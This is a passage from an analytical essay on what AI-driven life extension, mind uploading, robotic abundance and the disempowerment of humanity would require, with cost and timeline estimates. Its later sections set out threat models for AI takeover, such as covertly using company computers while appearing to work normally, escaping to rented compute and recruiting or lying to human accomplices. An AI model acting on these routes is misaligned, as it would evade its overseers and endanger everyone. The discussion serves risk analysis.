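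| Stage | Today's methods | Powerful AI, counting deaths | Powerful AI, trusted biomarker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a treatment | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Time until approval** | **16.5** | **10** | **5** |
| Reaching most people | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **26.5** | **15** | **10** |

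AI shortens the design stage by 3.5 years, more than any other stage before approval. A trusted biomarker saves another five years by shortening Phase 3 and the animal tests. Both AI timelines reach approval within Amodei's 5 to 10 years, though only just if researchers have to count deaths instead. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, regulators would approve the treatment between 2033 and 2038, but most people would not have it until sometime between 2038 and 2043.

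These dates could easily slip. If every candidate failed in Phase 2 and researchers had to start again, they would lose another 3.5 to 4.5 years. Finding the causes of ageing could take longer than any stage in the table, and nobody has a good estimate of how long. A cure for one disease could arrive much sooner, especially if doctors could see the benefit within weeks, as they can with psoriasis.

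### What an AI seeking control could also use

Some of what life extension requires would also help an AI take control. An autonomous laboratory that can make and test new treatments could also make a pathogen. Robots skilled enough to care for mice could probably do much of the repair work that AI now depends on people to do. An AI that ran thousands of experiments without asking for approval would already have money, materials and staff who were used to following its instructions. If Barnett and colleagues are right, life extension would also need a much larger industrial economy, and an AI that ran that economy could use it for other purposes.

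Other requirements, such as a biomarker of ageing, 20,000 elderly volunteers and approval from regulators, would be of little use in a takeover. They account for much of the delay in the table, so the abilities that would help a takeover would probably exist years before most people received the treatment.

People could choose to do without some of the more dangerous ones. Suppose they banned autonomous laboratories and used human technicians, and this doubled the time needed for design and animal tests. Approval would take 13 years instead of 10 if researchers had to count deaths, and seven years instead of five if they had a trusted biomarker.

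## What mind uploading requires

Nobody would have to grow old to show that uploading worked, so it would avoid one of the longest waits in life extension. But it needs far more information about each person than any medical treatment does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the job into three tasks: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer.

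The model has to be an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains the difference using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

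To extend a particular person's life, an emulation would also have to keep most of that person's memories and skills. A model that behaved and learned like a typical human would be very useful to science, but it would not extend anyone's life.

Sandberg and Bostrom think people could upload a mind without understanding how the brain produces thought, much as someone can copy a program without knowing how it works. The uploaders would need complete data on the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This assumes that details below some size don't matter, so that a simple rule can replace, for example, the chemistry at the junction between two cells. If details matter no matter how small they are, uploading is not feasible.

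Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected the right level to lie between networks of firing cells and the concentrations of chemicals inside those cells. They thought this would require scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

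### The largest brain maps so far

To map a brain's wiring, researchers treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Checked by people |
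|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female fruit fly's brain | 2020 | 25,000 | Yes |
| Whole brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | Yes |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2026 | Over 166,000 | Yes |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse brain | 2025 | About 120,000 | A small fraction |
| One cubic millimetre of human brain | 2024 | About 16,000 cells | 104 neurons |

The male fly's map has 125 million connections and more neurons than any other map. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the result of a decade-long partnership. The FlyWire project began correcting the software's tracing of a female fly's whole brain in 2019 and published the finished map in October 2024.

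### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many as the male fly's. Its volume is over a million times that of the human sample in the table.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

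An estimate for the mouse suggests that most of the cost of mapping a brain would come from correcting the tracing of its neurons by hand. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust calculation that 20 electron microscopes could photograph a whole mouse brain in about five years for $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has roughly 2,500 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same rate, photographing one in five years would take 50,000 microscopes and cost $500 billion to $750 billion. Correcting the tracing at the same cost per neuron would add $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

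AI is already reducing the larger of these costs. One of Google's tools starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods make important errors at most a tenth as often as earlier ones, which brings the cost of correction down to about that of photography. If this held for a human brain, the total cost would fall to between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

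Uploading one person would still cost about $1 trillion. To offer scans at $10,000 each, companies would have to cut the cost by a further factor of 100 million, which probably requires a different kind of scanner. One candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its connections. Researchers have used it to image entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, though not yet in enough detail.

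### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome shows which cells can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so. A common simple model of a neuron is

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼsⱼ(t)

where V is the cell's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ is how slowly it returns to rest. Each sⱼ is the signal arriving from another neuron, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and resets.

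The connectome shows which neurons to include in the sum, and the number of connections gives a rough idea of their strength, but it does not give the true values of w, τ or the threshold. Suppose a cell fires if its voltage rises by 15 millivolts, and ten of its neighbours send signals at once. The cell fires if each signal adds two millivolts, but not if each adds one. These two cases could look the same under an electron microscope, because it reveals little about the molecules that set these values. Electron microscopy also misses most of the chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

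How much this matters is uncertain. Scientists have had a connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986, but their models of the worm still reproduce only some of its behaviour. Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a model of 139,255 fly neurons that walks and grooms itself in a simulated body. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investment blog, the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections, which would mean that a person uploaded this way could not learn anything new.

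Researchers can work out some of the missing values by recording neurons in a living animal and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The highest share so far is about half in *C. elegans* and about 1 per cent in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording whole mammalian brains this way for the foreseeable future.

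Some researchers propose starting with small animals. They can record the activity of neurons in a worm, a fish or a fly and then map the same brain, which may show them how to predict a cell's behaviour from its shape and molecules. They could then apply this to a human scan. Google has released an early data set of this kind for one young zebrafish. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful models of brains with under a million neurons as increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Nobody knows whether rules learned from a fish would be accurate enough to preserve a person's memories.

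### Running the model

The third task is the closest to being possible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain, if similar, would need 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. A leading AI chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so holding one person's simulation in memory would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips.

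These figures are probably too low, because human neurons have more connections than mouse neurons. The figures would also rise steeply if the model had to include more chemistry. Even so, one upload running at normal speed would use less than 1 per cent of the computing speed that Aguirre would allow for one AI system.

### Whether any of this needs dangerous AI

Scanning mainly needs more and better machines. The AI that traces neurons is about as narrow as AlphaFold and is no more able to seize power. Working out how cells behave needs scientific discoveries, which Amodei's virtual biologists would presumably speed up. But experiments on worms and young fish are short, and scientists are already making progress with specialised tools. None of the three tasks clearly requires AI that could take control.

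Without such AI, though, uploading will probably take a long time. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* treats human emulation as inevitable but likely a few decades away. If powerful AI arrives in the next few years, people would have to spend decades keeping it from taking control while they developed uploading.

If many people upload, the computers they need could also run enough AIs to be dangerous. By Aguirre's rough figures, the computers needed for one upload could instead run between three and 340 language models at human speed. A world able to run a billion uploads could therefore run billions of AIs, the kind of population that Karnofsky warns about.

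Uploads could also be dangerous. Someone could copy a brilliant scientist a million times and run the copies at high speed, which would come close to Amodei's definition of powerful AI. The copies would at least start with human aims, and some researchers hope that AI modelled on the brain would be easier to align. But an ambitious person with a million loyal copies might not be much safer than a misaligned AI. Sandberg and Bostrom also note that partial results from brain emulation would help in building AI, so an uploading project could bring dangerous AI sooner.

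One way of uploading people would need superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, suggests that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct someone from videos, writings, medical records and other people's memories. The diary example is a reason to doubt this would work, since records hold much less information than a brain. An AI could fill the gaps with plausible inventions, and nobody would be able to tell.

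### Preserving people until uploading works

People could preserve a dying person's brain now and leave it for a later generation to scan, so the person doesn't have to survive until uploading is possible. Preservation needs no advanced AI, and it is the only step that would have to happen before AI became able to take control. Revival could wait a hundred years, until people had learned to build AI safely.

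Preserving brains for later uploading would not protect anyone from a catastrophe in the meantime. If civilisation collapsed, nobody would look after the brains. If AI took control, it would decide whether to revive them, though uploading might take fewer resources than any other way of keeping humans in existence.

The usual argument for brain preservation is that long-term memories and personality depend mainly on the connections between neurons, which do not disappear when the heart stops. Deep anaesthesia and extreme cold can stop much of the brain's activity, yet people wake up with their memories and personality. Preservation uses chemicals, low temperatures or both to hold the brain's structure in place.

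Connectomes are good evidence that brain preservation can work, because they all come from chemically preserved tissue in which the connections are still visible. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain to a similar standard. But the researchers in these cases could start immediately and in good conditions, whereas a patient may have been dead for hours before preservation begins. Visible connections also don't prove that the molecules controlling their strength have survived, and nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

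Experts are divided on whether brain preservation could work. In a survey run by supporters of preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived.

Even odds like these would affect Bostrom's argument for speed. Suppose that everyone had a 25 per cent chance of revival without superintelligence, followed by 1,400 more years of life. In the simple model, launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy only if

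(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40 + 0.25 × 1,400

x < 72%

The limit was 97 per cent without preservation. A 72 per cent risk is still enormous, and the calculation ignores discounting. It also assumes good preservation for everyone, which is far from true today.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even a perfect upload might not be conscious. Some philosophers think only living things can be. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the person behaves normally throughout. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part changed or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. He assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, and someone who already thinks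 biology is essential may accept that consciousness would fade.

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. Dave is still there, so the upload seems to be a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the original brain would turn the copy into Dave. On the other hand, if doctors replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, his brain would be fully uploaded after 100 months, and it would be hard to name the month in which he died. If he survives that, he might also survive a much faster replacement, or even an instant one.

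Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it, and he is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. But the methods that researchers are developing are destructive, because they cut the brain into slices. In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers were asked about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

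Better technology would not settle this, because an upload with Dave's memories would say it was Dave whichever view was right. The doubt matters most to healthy people, who could lose decades of ordinary life by uploading too soon, whereas someone whose brain is scanned after death has much less to lose.

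## What material abundance requires

Cheap food and housing raise no such doubts about identity. Some kinds of abundance need little beyond computers. Once a company has an AI that can teach algebra or draft a contract, serving another customer takes only more computing time. Tutoring, software, entertainment and much legal and medical advice could become nearly free for anyone with a phone.

Most household spending goes on physical things. Americans spend about 60 per cent of their money on housing, transport and food, so even if everything else became free, their incomes would go less than twice as far. A house needs land, timber, concrete and people to build it. Cheap energy needs power stations and cables, and a frail person needs someone to lift them out of bed. Better designs would save some of this work and material, but supplying eight billion people generously would take far more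 machines, mines and power stations than exist today.

AI may make virtual goods abundant without making material goods abundant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which people have engaging virtual worlds at almost no cost but struggle to afford anything that uses much land, energy or raw material.

### From human workers to robots that build robots

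Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages through which AI could expand physical production. They call it a rough research note, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify the process.

In the first stage, people still do the manual work and AI tells them how. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each worker and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what each worker produces, that better-run firms could triple output again, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. Even 10 may be too high, because well-run firms tend to hire good workers, so the first two gains probably overlap. This stage needs no new robots and could come quickly, though Davidson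 and Hadshar acknowledge that workers might lose some of their freedom.

In the second stage, robots take over manual tasks until they can do all of them, including making more robots. Mines, factories and machines would supply one another and could together reproduce the whole system, so no robot would have to copy itself. Growth would then no longer depend on the number of human workers.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from the atomic scale up. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals, so production could speed up again. Nobody has built machines that can do this for more than a few special purposes.

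### How fast robots could multiply

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the next doublings would take about a year each once AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One of their methods compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in

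5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster, but allow for the difficulty of building factories quickly.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A humanoid robot that worked day and night, at twice the pace of an average labourer, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New robots also need new factories, which brings the estimate back to around a year.

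Neither method is precise, and in one place the note gives the first doubling time as "a few years". In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, the researcher Damon Binder also gets roughly one year, even with heavy regulation, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. But all these calculations assume that labour is already free, so they can't be used to predict when it will become free.

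To see what the doubling time means for abundance, suppose that ten million robots, with their mines and factories, could reproduce without human help. After t years there would be

N(t) = 10 million × 2^(t/d)

robots, where d is the doubling time in years. One robot for each of eight billion people would take 9.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years from ten million robots to eight billion |
|---|---|
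| Six years, as in the most recent doubling | 58 |
| Two years | 19 |
| One year | 9.6 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.3 |

The last row reflects that manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings of their number. Eventually the number might double in weeks or days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so it is at least possible for complex things to multiply that fast. But one bottleneck, such as a type of factory that stayed difficult to build, could slow the whole process.

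Energy is a more distant limit. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, or more than 10,000 per person. However, industrial expansion on that scale could itself harm people.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change than this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes four steps: inventing a method, building products that use it, early adoption of those products, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs to suit it.

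In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the effects of AI will be gradual even if AI itself improves rapidly. Many of the limits lie outside the AI, in regulation, habits and institutions, so a better model doesn't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

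These are good reasons to doubt that hospitals or building sites will change within a year or two. They apply less well to a factory where robots make robots, since it has few employees whose habits need to change. Its owners would still need land, permits, a grid connection and customers. A company's first such factory might therefore take years and its fiftieth much less time, especially in a country whose government wanted it built.

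Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. That concession matters more now than when they made it in September 2025, because Amodei reports that AI increasingly helps build its successors.

### Robots in 2026

Robot production is growing quickly from a very low level. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Chinese companies made about 95 per cent of them. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly lower count. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research figures that put third-quarter shipments at another 16,000.

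Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. IDC estimates that about 70 per cent of those shipped in the first half went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The share going into ordinary jobs rose from about 16 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent.

The humanoid robots already at work mostly repeat one task in one place. Over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers considers few for a large distribution centre. At another company's sites, Digit was about 98 per cent accurate, so people may have had to deal with about one container in 50. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in regular production by the end of 2028, and thinks wheeled robots built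 for a particular job will do better in busy warehouses for now.

The main obstacle is now what robots can do rather than their price. The average humanoid sold for about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, less than a third of the figure Davidson and Hadshar used, but a cheap robot that can load sheet metal is still far from being able to repair a power station.

Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line this autumn. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, says the company will need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. At that rate, making ten million would take almost ten years. IDC expects the whole industry to ship more than 750,000 a year by 2030. If shipments then doubled annually, the total would pass ten million in 2033. No group of machines can reproduce without people today, and whether those robots could would depend on their skills and on the mines and factories around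 them.

### An economy that no longer needs people

An economy that supplied everyone without human labour could also keep running without humans. AI now depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which gives it a practical reason to keep them fed, healthy and at work, and gives workers the power to strike. Robots that could do this work would remove both protections. Davidson and Hadshar warn that faster industrial expansion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure.

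AI would probably become independent of human labour well before everyone had plenty. To be independent, it would have to produce chips, electricity, robots and spare parts, but no homes, meals or hospitals. In the example above, AI is independent at ten million robots, and if the number doubles every year, there is one robot per person 9.6 years later. The ten million is invented, but whatever the true number, keeping the machines going must take less industry than doing that and supplying eight billion people as well.

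Waiting for a clinical trial delays a cure but not a takeover, whereas building robots and factories slowly delays both abundance and AI's independence, which gives people more time to prepare. But once AI no longer needs people, slow growth only makes them wait longer for abundance. With a doubling time of two years, people in the example would go 19 years without the protection of being needed before they each had a robot.

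### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of such an economy even if no AI tried to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than we notice, because we have never lived without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

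AI then becomes better and cheaper than people in these roles. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officers and planners worries about falling behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together they end most people's wages, and with them most people's influence as workers and customers.

Governments would also have less reason to listen to their citizens. Some oil-rich states do not depend on taxing their citizens, so they can ignore most of them and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that taxed AI companies would be in a similar position, and with automated police and soldiers it would not have to worry about its forces refusing orders. Norway, however, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, although it had strong institutions beforehand and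 still needed its people to work.

Culture could change in the same way. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas whatever happened to the people who believed them. AI would also be better than people at exploiting incentives that already do harm, such as the profit from addictive entertainment.

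These losses make one another worse. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Voters might ask the government to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but they would then rely for their living on a government that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome, people are rich by today's standards but disempowered, because they direct an ever smaller share of economic activity. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live.

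### Whether honest AI would prevent it

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everybody could be gradually disempowered if AI systems were well aligned. Such systems would warn presidents and company heads that they were about to lose control, and would help them prevent it. Only a few dozen people would have to agree, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate.

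Davidson also thinks losing wages would not leave all humans poor. If AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to the people who own the companies. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. Davidson concludes that misaligned AI and a few people gaining extreme power are the more likely dangers. It seems to him about ten times less likely that alignment is solved and every human is disempowered anyway.

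This is a good argument that some people would stay in control, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else. Someone with no shares and no wages would depend on the owners or the government for a living. In the future Davidson thinks is more likely, everyone would have plenty only if those in charge chose to share.

A warning may also fail to change what leaders do. A president might believe that automating the army will weaken human control but do it anyway because a rival is automating its own. Davidson thinks AI could help leaders avoid such traps, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove those who hold back.

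Davidson also works out the most convincing version of the opposing view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, and no AI seeks power. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Some people still pay for honest AI, but they start fewer companies and own less of the economy every year.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as alignment. An AI that gives its customers the comforting answers they ask for is obeying them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such obedience is not enough. Davidson's objection is strongest if AI tells people what they need to know even when they don't want to hear it, and if enough of them act on it.

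### Stopping while people are still necessary

People might get much of the abundance and keep their bargaining power if they automated most work but not all of it. Suppose that only people could do a share s of today's work, that machines could do unlimited amounts of the rest, and that everyone moved into the human part. Total output could then grow by a factor of at most

a / s

where a is how many times more productive people became at the work they kept. If they kept a tenth of today's work and became no better at it, output could still grow tenfold. The world now produces about $14,000 a year for each person. Ten times that is $140,000, well above the present American average of about $90,000. Billionaires would not envy it, but it would end poverty if people shared it at all evenly. Land in popular cities would stay scarce under any amount of automation.

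Davidson and Hadshar's first stage also gives roughly tenfold growth while people do the manual work. But AI would plan nearly everything, and people would follow its instructions. A misaligned AI would then have an enormous workforce, even if people could refuse to continue.

It also matters which jobs people keep. If machines could do a job and only a law reserved it for humans, a government or an AI that ignored the law would not need the human workers. If the last human work were maintaining a few chip factories, several thousand engineers would have great bargaining power and everyone else would have none. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, probably because human work becomes more valuable while it is the scarce input, until too few tasks remain to employ everyone. People would have to stop automating well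 before that point, and *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume technical progress will continue without interruption.

Rivalry between countries makes stopping difficult. A country whose economy doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, while one that kept people necessary might grow only tenfold. Binder argues that this makes such restraint unstable. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in trying.

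An agreement to keep people necessary would therefore have to include every major industrial power. Inspectors could find mines, factories and power stations more easily than they could find an AI running on ordinary computers. But they would also have to know how much the robots could do without people, which a software update could change overnight.

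## What disempowering humanity requires

An AI might be able to disempower humanity before robots can run the economy without people. What it would need depends on its goal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when insiders estimate the probability of "doom", some mean literal human extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. An AI could cause a collapse without gaining control of anything. Gaining control is a separate goal, which it could achieve without killing many people.

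The table separates three things an AI might do, from the least demanding to the most.

| | Causing a catastrophe | Taking and keeping control | Killing everyone and surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Perhaps only one field, such as biology or hacking | Many fields, including strategy and persuasion | Many fields, plus ways to find and reach every surviving group |
| Coordination | One AI or one person may be enough | Probably many copies working together for years | Many copies, with no human help by the end |
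| Physical reach | One weapon or one vital system | Enough force to defeat or deter armies | Everywhere that people live |
| Freedom from human upkeep | None | Little, as long as people keep working for it | Complete |

### Causing a catastrophe

Someone who only wants to do damage doesn't have to hold territory afterwards, or even survive. A person with a narrow biological tool might therefore succeed, and so might an AI that didn't care what happened to itself. How much AI would help such a person depends partly on whether good advice is enough to make someone competent in a laboratory.

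*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without teachers on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using one that does not cause disease. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading AI models of the time, without the usual filters for dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

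AI seems to have helped somewhat with individual steps, as the group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

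So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. On the other hand, the models are now well over a year old, and beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. A trained biologist would miss fewer of these errors. The trial also didn't test an AI that directed skilled staff or ran an automated laboratory, which is how Amodei's virtual biologists would work.

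### Taking control by weight of numbers

To take control, an AI would have to defeat or deter everyone who resisted, and keep doing so. Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of this. Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems with only human-level skills could also do it if there were enough of them.

The 2022 essay assumes that developers use about 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could instead provide

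10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Aguirre roughly estimates that running a language model at human speed takes 10 to 100 times more computation than assumed, which would reduce the number of copies to between 3 million and 30 million. If training also took only 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit that Aguirre proposes, there would be between 3,000 and 30,000 copies. That is comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than a rival civilisation, although the developer could rent more computers.

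People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks the AI systems would find a way round it. They would need a "headquarters", property where they could run computers and build machines without interference. They might recruit people to acquire it, or secretly use a company's own computers while appearing to do their normal work. They would behave well most of the time, so people would keep giving them more work and more machines.

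Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would save us, because AIs, like rebels in a civil war, might avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together. Running only a few AI systems would also be dangerous, because one that escaped could rent or hack some of the many computers being used for other things and make more copies of itself.

The argument assumes that AI systems would cooperate against people. Karnofsky makes this assumption deliberately, to ask what would happen if they did. Copies of one model might well share aims, but systems from rival companies might not, and any of them could report the plan. If enough AI systems sided with people, the number of copies would no longer decide the outcome. The swarm in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed that some unwanted cooperation is already possible, but a brief attack requires much less secrecy and trust than a conspiracy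 that lasts for years.

AI systems would also need a way to act in the physical world. In a paper on robotics, RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots might one day need only a software update to serve a hostile AI. Today's humanoid robots can do very little, so for now an AI would usually have to get a person to carry out physical tasks.

### Getting people to help

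AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

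In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage in the policy discussions seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were also very bad at noticing when the other side made things up, so an AI seeking their help would risk little by lying.

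But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Covert persuasion has been much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

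Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments that require people to hear an argument probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to talk to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has carried over to the real world.

This is reassuring about an AI that tries to win over the public, but an AI that needs accomplices doesn't have to change the average opinion. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to do something seriously wrong, it would have 100 helpers. But if only one in 100 of the others reported it, the authorities would receive about 10,000 reports, so it would need to choose its targets well or disguise what it was asking for.

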